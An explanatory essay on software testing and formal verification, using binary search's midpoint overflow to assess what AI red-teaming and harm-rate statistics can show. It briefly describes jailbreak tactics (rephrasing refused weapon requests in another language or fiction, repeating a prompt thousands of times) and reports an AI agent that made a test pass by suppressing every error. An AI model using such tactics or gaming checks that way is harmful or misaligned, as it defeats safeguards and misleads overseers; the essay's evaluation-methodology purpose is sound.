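# What software testing research teaches about searching for failures versus proving their absence in AI

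## Two ways to gain confidence in a system

Software testing and formal verification are the two established ways to gain confidence that a program does what its makers intend. Testers run the program on chosen inputs and look for failures. People who verify a program analyze its code, usually with a proof tool, to try to show that no input can make it fail. Both practices are more than fifty years old, and researchers have measured what each one finds and misses and how much work it takes.

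Developers of AI systems have the same two options. They can attack a model with prompts until it misbehaves, which is called red-teaming, or try to prove mathematical limits on what a neural network will output. How much of the software experience applies to AI depends on the details of how these methods work, and a routine of about a dozen lines can show most of those details.

### What counts as a failure

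The routine is binary search, which finds a value in a sorted array (a numbered list). It compares the value with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats on what remains, so searching a million entries takes about twenty steps.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The specification for binary search is short. If the routine returns a position, the value must be at that position, and if it returns "not found", the value must not be in the array. The caller must also guarantee beforehand that the array is sorted, a requirement called a precondition.

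An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an observed output counts as a failure. A tester can build one for binary search in minutes. It checks whether the returned position holds the target value or, after a "not found", scans the whole array for it. Most software has no oracle that is this easy to build. Testers of a video player, for example, often check only for crashes, so they miss failures that don't cause one.

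### The midpoint bug

Programmers have long made mistakes when implementing binary search. Jon Bentley, author of the textbook *Programming Pearls*, set it as an exercise for professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that about 90% of them still had bugs in their code after half an hour of testing and fixing it. Bentley's published version had a correctness proof and had passed its tests, but Joshua Bloch's *Extra, Extra* (2006) revealed that it also had a bug. The same bug was in the binary search Bloch had written for Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

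The fault is in the line that computes the midpoint, `(low + high) / 2`, where `low` and `high` mark the ends of the range still being searched. Java stores both as 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If `low + high` is larger than that, the result wraps around and becomes negative.

Suppose the array has 1.5 billion entries, numbered from zero, and the value lies in the upper half. The first midpoint is 749,999,999. The routine discards the lower half and sets `low` to 750,000,000, while `high` stays at 1,499,999,999. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, is too large for a 32-bit integer, so the machine stores −2,044,967,297 instead. Half of that is still negative, so Java stops with an error because no entry has a negative position. In C the consequences are unpredictable. Writing the midpoint as `low + (high - low) / 2` gives the same answer and never leaves the permitted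 range.

The bug needs an array of about 2³⁰ entries, roughly a billion. At four bytes each, they fill four gigabytes, which was not feasible when Bentley wrote. But failures are common once an array is that large. Half of all searches in the array above fail on their second step, while no search fails in an array below the threshold. A tester who chose array lengths uniformly from the range Java permits would have hit the bug within a few tries. Real testers missed it because they used small arrays, which fit in memory.

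### Searching for failures

*Fuzzing* means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. The crudest fuzzers produce random bytes. The widely used coverage-guided kind, of which LLVM's *libFuzzer* is an example, also measures *coverage*, the share of the program's code that the tests have exercised, and steers by it:

1. The tester supplies some seeds, which are ordinary valid inputs. They form the corpus.
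2. The fuzzer picks an input from the corpus and mutates it, for instance by flipping a few bits or deleting a chunk.
3. It runs the program on the mutant and records which parts of the code execute.
4. If the mutant reached code that no earlier input had reached, it joins the corpus. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.
5. If the program crashed or hung, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it. Then the loop returns to step 2.

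Step 4 matters most. A random string will almost never pass ten checks in a row, but one that passes the first check stays in the corpus, and its mutated copies provide many chances to pass the second. Fuzzing teams also compile the program with sanitizers, which are extra checks that make the program crash on memory errors that would otherwise be silent, so the oracle can detect them.

Line coverage feedback does not help a fuzzer find the midpoint bug in binary search. The overflow depends on the values that pass through a line, which line coverage does not record. An array of ten entries is enough to execute every line, including the faulty one, so coverage reaches 100% almost at once and then provides no signal to guide the fuzzer towards longer arrays.

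A crash detector would also overlook a binary search that calmly returns the wrong position. *Property-based testing* addresses that weakness: the developer states a rule that should hold for all valid inputs, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, illustrate the idea with a sorting function. A conventional test lists a few inputs by hand beside the expected outputs. The property-based test contains no expected outputs. It has a generator, which produces arbitrary lists of integers, and a property, which requires each entry of the result to be no larger than the next. (A function that always returned an empty list would pass this test, since the property does not require the output to contain the original numbers. Incomplete properties are easy to write.)

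When a generated input breaks the property, the tool *shrinks* it. It deletes elements and replaces large numbers with small ones, reruns the test after each change, and keeps every change that leaves the test failing. Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* presents five plausible but wrong versions of binary search. One fails when searching for 0 in a list that contains only 0, because the loop ends before comparing anything. A generator might first find that fault with a list of forty large numbers. Shrinking would reduce the list to something like Meyer's example, which a person can trace on paper.

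Testers also need a way to choose the property. Maaz and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the documentation and code of Python packages and proposes properties on its own. Run on more than 100 packages, it produced 984 bug reports. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand and judged 56% valid. One valid report identified a function in the numerical library NumPy that sometimes drew negative numbers from a distribution that has only positive ones. Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but the function returned other weekdays for some years under the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that they intended this, because of the difference between calendar systems. The function worked as designed and the oracle was wrong, but only the maintainers could settle that. In another run, a test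 passed at first because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error.

### What passing tests leave open

Meyer points out that a failed test proves a program incorrect, as validly as any proof in mathematics. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic explanation of why a successful test does not prove a program correct. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

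By the same arithmetic, the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its working life, so nearly all of its possible errors would never matter to anyone. Dijkstra argued that users still need every product to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for. Testing is more informative when someone knows roughly what inputs a system will face, because statisticians can then estimate the *residual risk*, the probability of failure that remains after testing ends.

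People often quote the remark as a dismissal of testing. Dijkstra probably meant it that way; two years later, in *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs. Meyer prefers to read it as an advertisement for testing, since a reliable way to find bugs is worth having. Both readings are compatible with the logic, but they differ on how much one needs to know about the bugs that testing misses.

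### Proving that no failure exists

Dijkstra proposed using the mechanism's internal structure rather than treating it as a black box. Someone who can see how a multiplier or a program is built can reason about a whole class of inputs at once. Several techniques do this, and they differ widely in how much effort they take and how much they establish.

Type checking is the form of proof that takes the least effort. Java's compiler rejects any program that passes text where binary search expects an integer. This check covers every possible run, so programmers get a small proof each time they compile. The proof is weak because the type `int` guarantees only that `low + high` is a 32-bit whole number, which still allows the sum to overflow to a negative number such as −2,044,967,297.

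*Model checking* automatically explores a program's possible states, either all of them or all up to a stated bound. A state is a snapshot of everything that determines what the program can do next. The method is most useful when several processes run at once, because a failure may then depend on an order of events that testers would rarely reproduce. Godefroid, in *Between Testing and Verification*, gives the example of exploring every execution of a communication protocol with up to 50 message exchanges, which is often enough to test such a protocol thoroughly. Full exploration would count as verification, but Godefroid writes that in practice the checker covers particular properties under particular assumptions about the environment, often approximately, and that the result should be called "super testing". Some tools explore a simplified model instead of the program itself. Meyer notes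 that an engineer must then check that any bug found in the model also exists in the real program.

The bugs a bounded check can find depend on what it limits. A check of all arrays of up to ten entries would miss the midpoint bug, as the tests did. A checker that limits the loop to two rounds, doesn't limit the array's length and models 32-bit arithmetic could find it, because the bug appears in the second round on the array of 1.5 billion entries.

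Deductive proof has no such bound. For a loop, it rests on an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that each round preserves. For binary search, the invariant is that every entry before `low` is smaller than the value sought and every entry after `high` is larger. This holds at the start because no entries lie outside the stretch from `low` to `high`. If the middle entry is too small, so is everything before it, because the array is sorted, and `low` can move past the middle entry without breaking the invariant. The same reasoning applies to `high` when the middle entry is too large. Once `low` has passed `high`, the invariant implies that the value is nowhere in the array. The stretch also shrinks in every round, so the loop must end. This argument covers arrays of every length. Tools such as Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research with a built-in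 verifier, check such arguments mechanically, without running the program.

Bentley's proof that the faulty program was correct needs the midpoint to lie between `low` and `high`. His text, as Bloch quotes it, says the line sets `m` to the average of the two bounds, rounded down. This is true for mathematical integers but not for 32-bit integers, and it is the only error in the proof.

A *formal proof* is a machine-checked argument that a mathematical model of a system meets its specification for every input covered. It shows the absence of failures only as far as its *proof assumptions* hold. These are everything the proof takes for granted: the specification, the unproved code, the hardware and the proof tool. This limit was known before 2006. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra had already answered the complaint that real computers lack perfect arithmetic by saying that the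 programmer should write down the properties the arithmetic must have. For one program in the text, that meant exact integers up to twice the size of the input. Meyer quotes a 1983 column in which Bentley called the proof unfinished by some standards and asked how one would rule out "word overflow". Bloch's post answered that question more than twenty years later.

Better tools do not close the gap on their own. Dafny's ordinary integers are unbounded, so Dasdan had to add an assertion that the sum stays within the 32-bit limit. With it, Dafny rejects the old formula and accepts the corrected one. In Escher Technologies' *verifying a binary search part 2* (2010), published four years after Bloch's post, a commercial verifier gave no warning about the old formula. When a reader asked about overflow, the company agreed that the tool should have warned, and explained that users could not yet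 specify the limits of the machine's integer types. Python's standard library still contains the old formula, which is correct there because Python's integers grow as large as needed.

Bloch concluded that it is "not sufficient merely to prove a program correct" and that one must also test it. The story only partly supports this, since the tests had missed the overflow too. A test does run on the machine's real arithmetic, whether or not anyone remembered to specify it, but this helps only if the code tested is the code that will be used. Dasdan reports 9,566 passing tests of binary search and related routines, all in Python, where no test of any size could have exposed the overflow.

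### The counterparts in AI

In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system behave in a forbidden way. A tester might ask a chatbot for instructions to build a weapon, receive a refusal, and try again in another language or inside a fictional scene. Automated versions resemble the fuzzing loop. They alter seed prompts, run the model and keep the variants that come closest to succeeding. A person or a second model acts as the oracle, and testers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that the oracle counts as successful. The older habit in machine learning is to test a model mostly by scoring it on examples held back from its training data. *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models* argues that such scoring discourages developers from searching for corner cases, which software testers have looked for over decades.

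*Neural network verification* means proving that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated region. For an image classifier, this might mean proving that the label stays the same for every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. There are too many such pictures to test them all, so a verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs. Like Dafny, it works from a mathematical description of the system.

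Language models, the networks behind chatbots, differ from binary search in ways that affect both methods. One difference is that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one day and a full answer the next. A bad answer still proves that bad answers are possible, but a good answer doesn't show that the same prompt will get a good answer next time, whereas a passing test of binary search shows that the program handles that input correctly. Testers can switch the randomness off, but then they are testing a different configuration from the one most users use.

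A language model's behaviour is also learned. Bloch could point to a single line and replace it, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training. No programmer wrote any of them for a purpose, and retraining the model to remove one fault may alter its behaviour elsewhere. Coverage is also much less meaningful, because nearly the same arithmetic runs for every prompt and a fuzzer has no unexplored branches to steer towards. Dijkstra's alternative to treating a program as a black box is harder to apply too. He wanted programmers to let proof and program "grow hand in hand", so that the program's structure would make the proof easy. Developers can inspect a network's weights, but nobody arranged them with a proof in mind.

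Finally, "harmful" has no exact definition. Binary search has an exact specification, but no one has written a comparable one for a harmful answer. A list of forbidden words would not work, because the same paragraph on drug doses can help a nurse and endanger someone in despair. A red team can work without a definition if someone judges each answer, although two judges may disagree, as the agent and the maintainers did over Easter. A verifier first needs someone to replace "harmful" with a mathematical property, and the proof will then cover only that property.

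## Theory: what a run of tests without a failure shows

A run of passing tests puts an upper limit on how often a program plausibly fails, though it can't prove that the program has no bugs. Deriving the limit takes a few lines of algebra. It is harder to determine when the limit applies and whether it can ever be low enough for a system whose failures can kill people.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets. A tester draws *n* inputs independently from the same stream, runs them all and sees no failure. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean run would be a remarkable stroke of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of *p* that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

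(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, so the equation becomes *np* = −ln 0.05 = 2.996. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests. The limit is 0.3% after 1,000 tests without a failure, and three in a million after a million.

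The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, and we can't tell which by counting clean tests. The derivation also assumes that the oracle detects every failure and that the test inputs come from the *operational distribution*, the mix of inputs a system meets in real use. A million clean binary searches on arrays of up to a thousand entries would put the failure rate below three in a million. That is correct for arrays of that size, because the midpoint bug never causes a failure in them. But the limit doesn't apply to the array of 1.5 billion entries, where half of all searches fail.

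### One failure in a billion hours

Software doesn't wear out, and a deterministic program handles a given input in a given state the same way every time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) explain that such a program still has a failure rate because its environment feeds it an unpredictable sequence of inputs. If *K* inputs arrive each hour and each causes a failure with probability *p*, the chance of a failure within *t* hours is about 1 − e^(−Kpt). Testers can then count hours instead of inputs, and after *t* hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/*t* per hour.

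This became a problem when civil aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

A single system that just met the requirement would run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, on average before its first failure. To show by the rule of three that its failure rate is no higher, testers would have to run it without failure for three times as long, over 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, and found that even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They added that budgets rarely allow more than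 ten copies.

Engineers had hoped to get round this in two ways. The first was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the ten-hour target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and removing each one improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

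The other hope was to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it implies, because some inputs are hard for everyone. It is also impractical to show that a particular set of versions is independent enough, because that means measuring how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

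Programs that rarely receive input are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's stricter target takes 16 days. The exception doesn't cover flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be after a clean run. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for *t₀* hours without failure will survive another *t* hours is

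t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of surviving another thousand, and only a 10% chance of surviving another nine thousand. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can claim more, but that claim rests almost entirely on the earlier trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests for a thousand hours can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they more or less believed it before testing.

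A good track record doesn't justify that much trust. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, the same kind of calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next. Fixing a fault may also introduce a new one, so the evidence from earlier tests carries over only if one is already confident in the fix. Retraining a language model poses the same problem.

Regulators have mostly accepted the argument. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could support one. British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and to design the plant to be safe enough at that failure rate. The nuclear approach seems more honest, since it changes the plant to fit the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini did not think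 formal proof removed the problem either, because proofs can contain errors and describe a model of the system rather than the system itself.

### Testing as species discovery

The 3/*n* bound uses only whether each test passed. A fuzzer records much more, including which path each input took through the code. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses this information with a method borrowed from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest from a sample that inevitably misses the rare ones. Each test input is treated as an animal, and the path it takes as its species.

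The central tool is the Good–Turing estimate. The probability that the next input will show a new behaviour is approximately

f₁ / n,

where *f₁* is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and *n* is the number of tests run. Suppose a fuzzer has run 1,000 inputs. Five common paths account for 992 of them, and each of the other eight inputs took a path that no other input took. The estimate is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. To see why this works, remove one of the 1,000 inputs at random and ask whether its path still appears among the other 999. It is missing only if the input was one of those eight, which has a probability of 0.8%. Input number 1,001 stands in almost the same relation to the thousand before it.

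Böhme counts a crash as a species of its own, even on a familiar path. If nothing has crashed yet, every possible crash is an undiscovered species, so the chance that the next input crashes can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new species. The estimate of that second chance is therefore an upper limit on residual risk. After the fuzzer AFL had run for 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, it had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which puts the estimated chance of finding a new path with the next input at 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million. At that rate, the expected wait for another new path was about 15 minutes.

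This is a loose limit on crashes. The rule of three applied to the same 63.6 million clean inputs gives about 5 in 100 million, some 150 times lower, because Good–Turing counts every new behaviour and most new behaviours are harmless. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop. AFL by itself displays the time since it last found a new path, but that figure varied by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds when used to estimate how soon the next would come. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme doesn't specify how much fuzzing is enough, so the company's researchers decided mostly from experience.

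The computer scientist John Rushby objected in 1992 that nobody can extrapolate from tested software to untested software. Engineers can load a bridge at a few critical points and infer how it behaves in between because its behaviour is continuous, but changing one bit can make a program do something completely different. Böhme replies that the species estimators require only that future inputs come from the same source as past ones, not that similar inputs behave alike.

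A coverage-guided fuzzer violates that condition by design, because every discovery changes the corpus from which it generates new inputs. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the tests had covered 70.5% of the statements. Extrapolation predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had reached a new region of the program that nothing in the earlier sample pointed to. Most of the other forecasts were within a percentage point. Across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found that the bias shrank as campaigns grew longer, so early estimates are the least reliable.

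Estimating the total number of behaviours a fuzzer could ever reach is more ambitious than estimating the chance that its next input finds a new one, and there is weaker evidence that it works. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) is a plan to check 12 such estimators, with no results yet. The researchers will generate 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, whose reachable code is known in advance, and compare the estimates with the known amount. For 32 real programs, where the right answer is unknown, they will check whether the estimates change when the test data is grouped into time blocks of different lengths, which shouldn't affect a sound estimate. There is reason to expect problems, because a 2024 study they cite, by Kuznetsov and colleagues, used similar estimators to predict how many deliberately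 planted faults a test suite could detect and found that the answers depended on how the tests were grouped.

Even a perfect estimator would measure the residual risk only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations. If the fuzzer never builds an array of a billion entries, the estimate for the faulty binary search will be close to zero.

### What a clean red-team result is worth

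AI laboratories often report that a model gave no harmful answers to some set of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-failure argument to such reports. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited set of attack prompts, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur traces the bound to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal, which applied it to groups of patients in which no one had suffered side effects.

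Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is *p* and that it is half of *p*. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first divided by its probability under the second:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds that the model is the riskier one. With 520 prompts and *p* at 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so a person who started at even odds would now put the chance at 7%. With *p* at 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only to 44%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because both models would probably have passed.

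Kaur turns this into required sample sizes:

| What a clean result should achieve | *p* = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is the riskier one | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut those odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Be less than 5% likely if the harm rate is *p* | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

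The last row is the rule of three solved for *n*. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for harms that occur once in a hundred prompts but far too few for those that occur once in ten thousand. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a feasible maximum and calculates that a clean result of that size could not even halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. That maximum is probably too low. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which OpenAI has a new model write the next response in stored conversations from an earlier one. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* puts the trial at roughly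 1.3 million conversations across four models. But ten times as many prompts lower the detectable rate only tenfold, and something still has to judge every answer. If the judge misses some harmful answers, the bound covers only the kind it catches.

These sample sizes assume independent prompts. Benchmark authors often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Treating these results as independent repeats the mistake engineers made with voting programs. Survey statisticians correct for related results with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the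 upper limit would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that substituting the smaller sample size is only an approximation.

The problem is greater when attackers adapt. Suppose an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last refusal. Those prompts are neither independent nor alike, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a different attacker who knows nothing about the first attempt. Counting the hundred prompts separately would inflate the sample a hundredfold, and this error would always favour the laboratory.

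One trial can still provide strong evidence. Kaur illustrates this with invented percentages, in which an attack campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much at a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the campaign would instead break acceptable models 85% of the time, an unsuccessful attack reduces the odds by only a third. The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how much a failed attack means. Laboratories would also have to run the same attack on a model known to be acceptable, as well as on one known to be unsafe. Real percentages of this kind are scarce.

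The same caution applies to Kaur's figures for statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference between two models. A test the size of AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Kaur assumed the harm rates and used only the size of each benchmark, so the figures don't measure how often any actual model misbehaves.

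### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Unlike testers of binary search, testers of a language model can sometimes measure the probability of a harmful answer they have never seen. The model draws its answers at random, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and use it to predict what will happen at a scale they can't test.

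The method goes as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt in a sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare such a score is in the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that these points will lie close to a straight line.
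4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment and read off the score of the worst one.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If these scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, though every prompt in the sample had a far lower probability of doing so.

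Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 generated requests for each of several dangerous substances. When they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the large average error suggests that some of the misses were enormous. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

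Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt and looked for a telltale word. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but they say deployed models handle billions of queries a day.

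Other researchers make rare failures more common during the test and then correct for this. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and gives less weight to those the original was less likely to produce. It can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples per prompt, whereas 500 samples from the original without a failure would only show that the rate is below 0.6%. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for increasingly extreme behaviour in rounds. They keep the worst prompts from each round, generate similar ones and multiply the probabilities, so six rounds at one in ten each would give one in a million. They applied this to runaway and repetitive answers in 12 models. Their prompts are strings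 of words picked by a random procedure, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

All these methods need test inputs that represent real use, and statistics can't make up for inputs that don't. In Kaur's extreme case, every harmful answer comes from a type of prompt that testers almost never send and users almost always do, so a model can pass every test and still fail almost constantly in use. Kaur also compared two popular attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were about three times as close to one another as to the real queries. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because they were meant to imitate attackers and the real queries came from ordinary users. A large public collection of real attacks would settle whether the benchmarks are representative,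 but Kaur knows of none.

Testers can obtain representative inputs for ordinary use. Williams and colleagues replay stored conversations, which are samples of what people actually asked, and Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage. Both methods assume that future users will resemble past ones.

Attackers have no reason to choose inputs at random. Butler and Finelli could treat inputs as random because nothing in a flight computer's environment selects them to make it fail. Someone who knew about the midpoint bug could make the program fail as often as they liked by sending enormous arrays. A low failure rate also gives little protection against attackers. If a prompt draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a user who sends it once will almost certainly get a refusal, but an attacker who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer,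 by the same arithmetic that gives the 3/*n* bound. Most attackers won't need that many tries, because they can read each refusal and change the prompt.

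## Theory: when slower systematic analysis beats cheap random search

Random tests take little effort to create because nobody has to think about which inputs to choose. A tester who studies the program first can choose each input for a reason, but a machine could run many random tests in the meantime. Two classic textbooks of the 1970s disagreed about which approach is better. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) recount in *Proportional sampling strategy* that one called random testing "probably the poorest" way to choose tests, while the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

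### Sorting inputs into classes

The systematic method in this dispute was partition testing. The tester divides the possible inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, then tests at least one input from each class. For binary search, the classes might be arrays with the target value at the start, in the middle, at the end or missing.

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, used simulation to compare partition testing with random testing. They generated imaginary programs with 25 or 50 classes of inputs. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing ran one test in each class, while random testing ran the same number of tests on inputs chosen at random, regardless of class. Partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure. On average, 32 random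 tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing is more efficient if designing the classes adds more than 28% to the work per test.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they varied the number of classes, the number of tests per class and the failure rates. They report that random testing was always at least 80% as effective. (This seems to be an average of ratios from separate trials. In the case with the widest gap, random testing found a failure 34% of the time and partition testing 49%, which is closer to 70%.)

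A simple case shows why the gap is usually small. Suppose a program's inputs fall into 50 equally large classes, one input in a thousand fails, and all the failing inputs are in one class. That class then has a failure rate of 5%, so partition testing with one test per class has a 5% chance of finding a failure. Fifty random tests have a 4.9% chance. On average, one of them falls in the bad class. Sometimes two do and sometimes none do, but this hardly matters when a single test there will probably miss the failure. If every input in the bad class fails, partition testing is certain to find a failure, but random testing still finds one about 64% of the time.

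Classes help much more when they concentrate failures that random tests would rarely reach. The four classes for binary search above don't concentrate the midpoint bug's failures, because each mixes small arrays with enormous ones. A class for arrays of more than 2³⁰ entries would expose the bug within a few tests, but only a tester who already suspected the arithmetic would think of it. Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which focuses on routines that were written by the least experienced programmer, have failed before or changed late in the project. They warned that these tests provide little evidence of reliability once the faults they exposed are fixed.

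Other researchers thought the verdict on partition testing was too harsh. Chen and colleagues explain that partition testing never does worse than random testing if each class receives tests in proportion to its size, and *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are incorrect. The comparison also depends on how much the classes differ in size. Suppose one of 25 classes contains nearly all the inputs, and each class has the same small chance of failing on every input. Nearly all random tests then fall in that one class, while partition tests cover all 25, so partition testing is almost 25 times as likely to find a failure.

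### How slow a systematic method can be

Duran and Ntafos gave both methods the same number of tests. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, gave them the same amount of time. Their model works as follows:

- The program has a finite number of inputs, which fall into *k* classes. Either every input in a class reveals the same error or none of them reveals any. Böhme and Paul call these classes error-based partitions. Nobody knows beforehand which ones contain errors.
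- Random testing draws each test from all the inputs with equal probability. A test takes 1 unit of time, and many tests land in classes that earlier ones have already covered.
- Systematic testing picks an untested class at random and runs one input from it. It never repeats a class, but each test takes *c* units because of the analysis needed to choose it.
- A method reaches confidence *x* when the classes it has tested contain a share *x* of all inputs.

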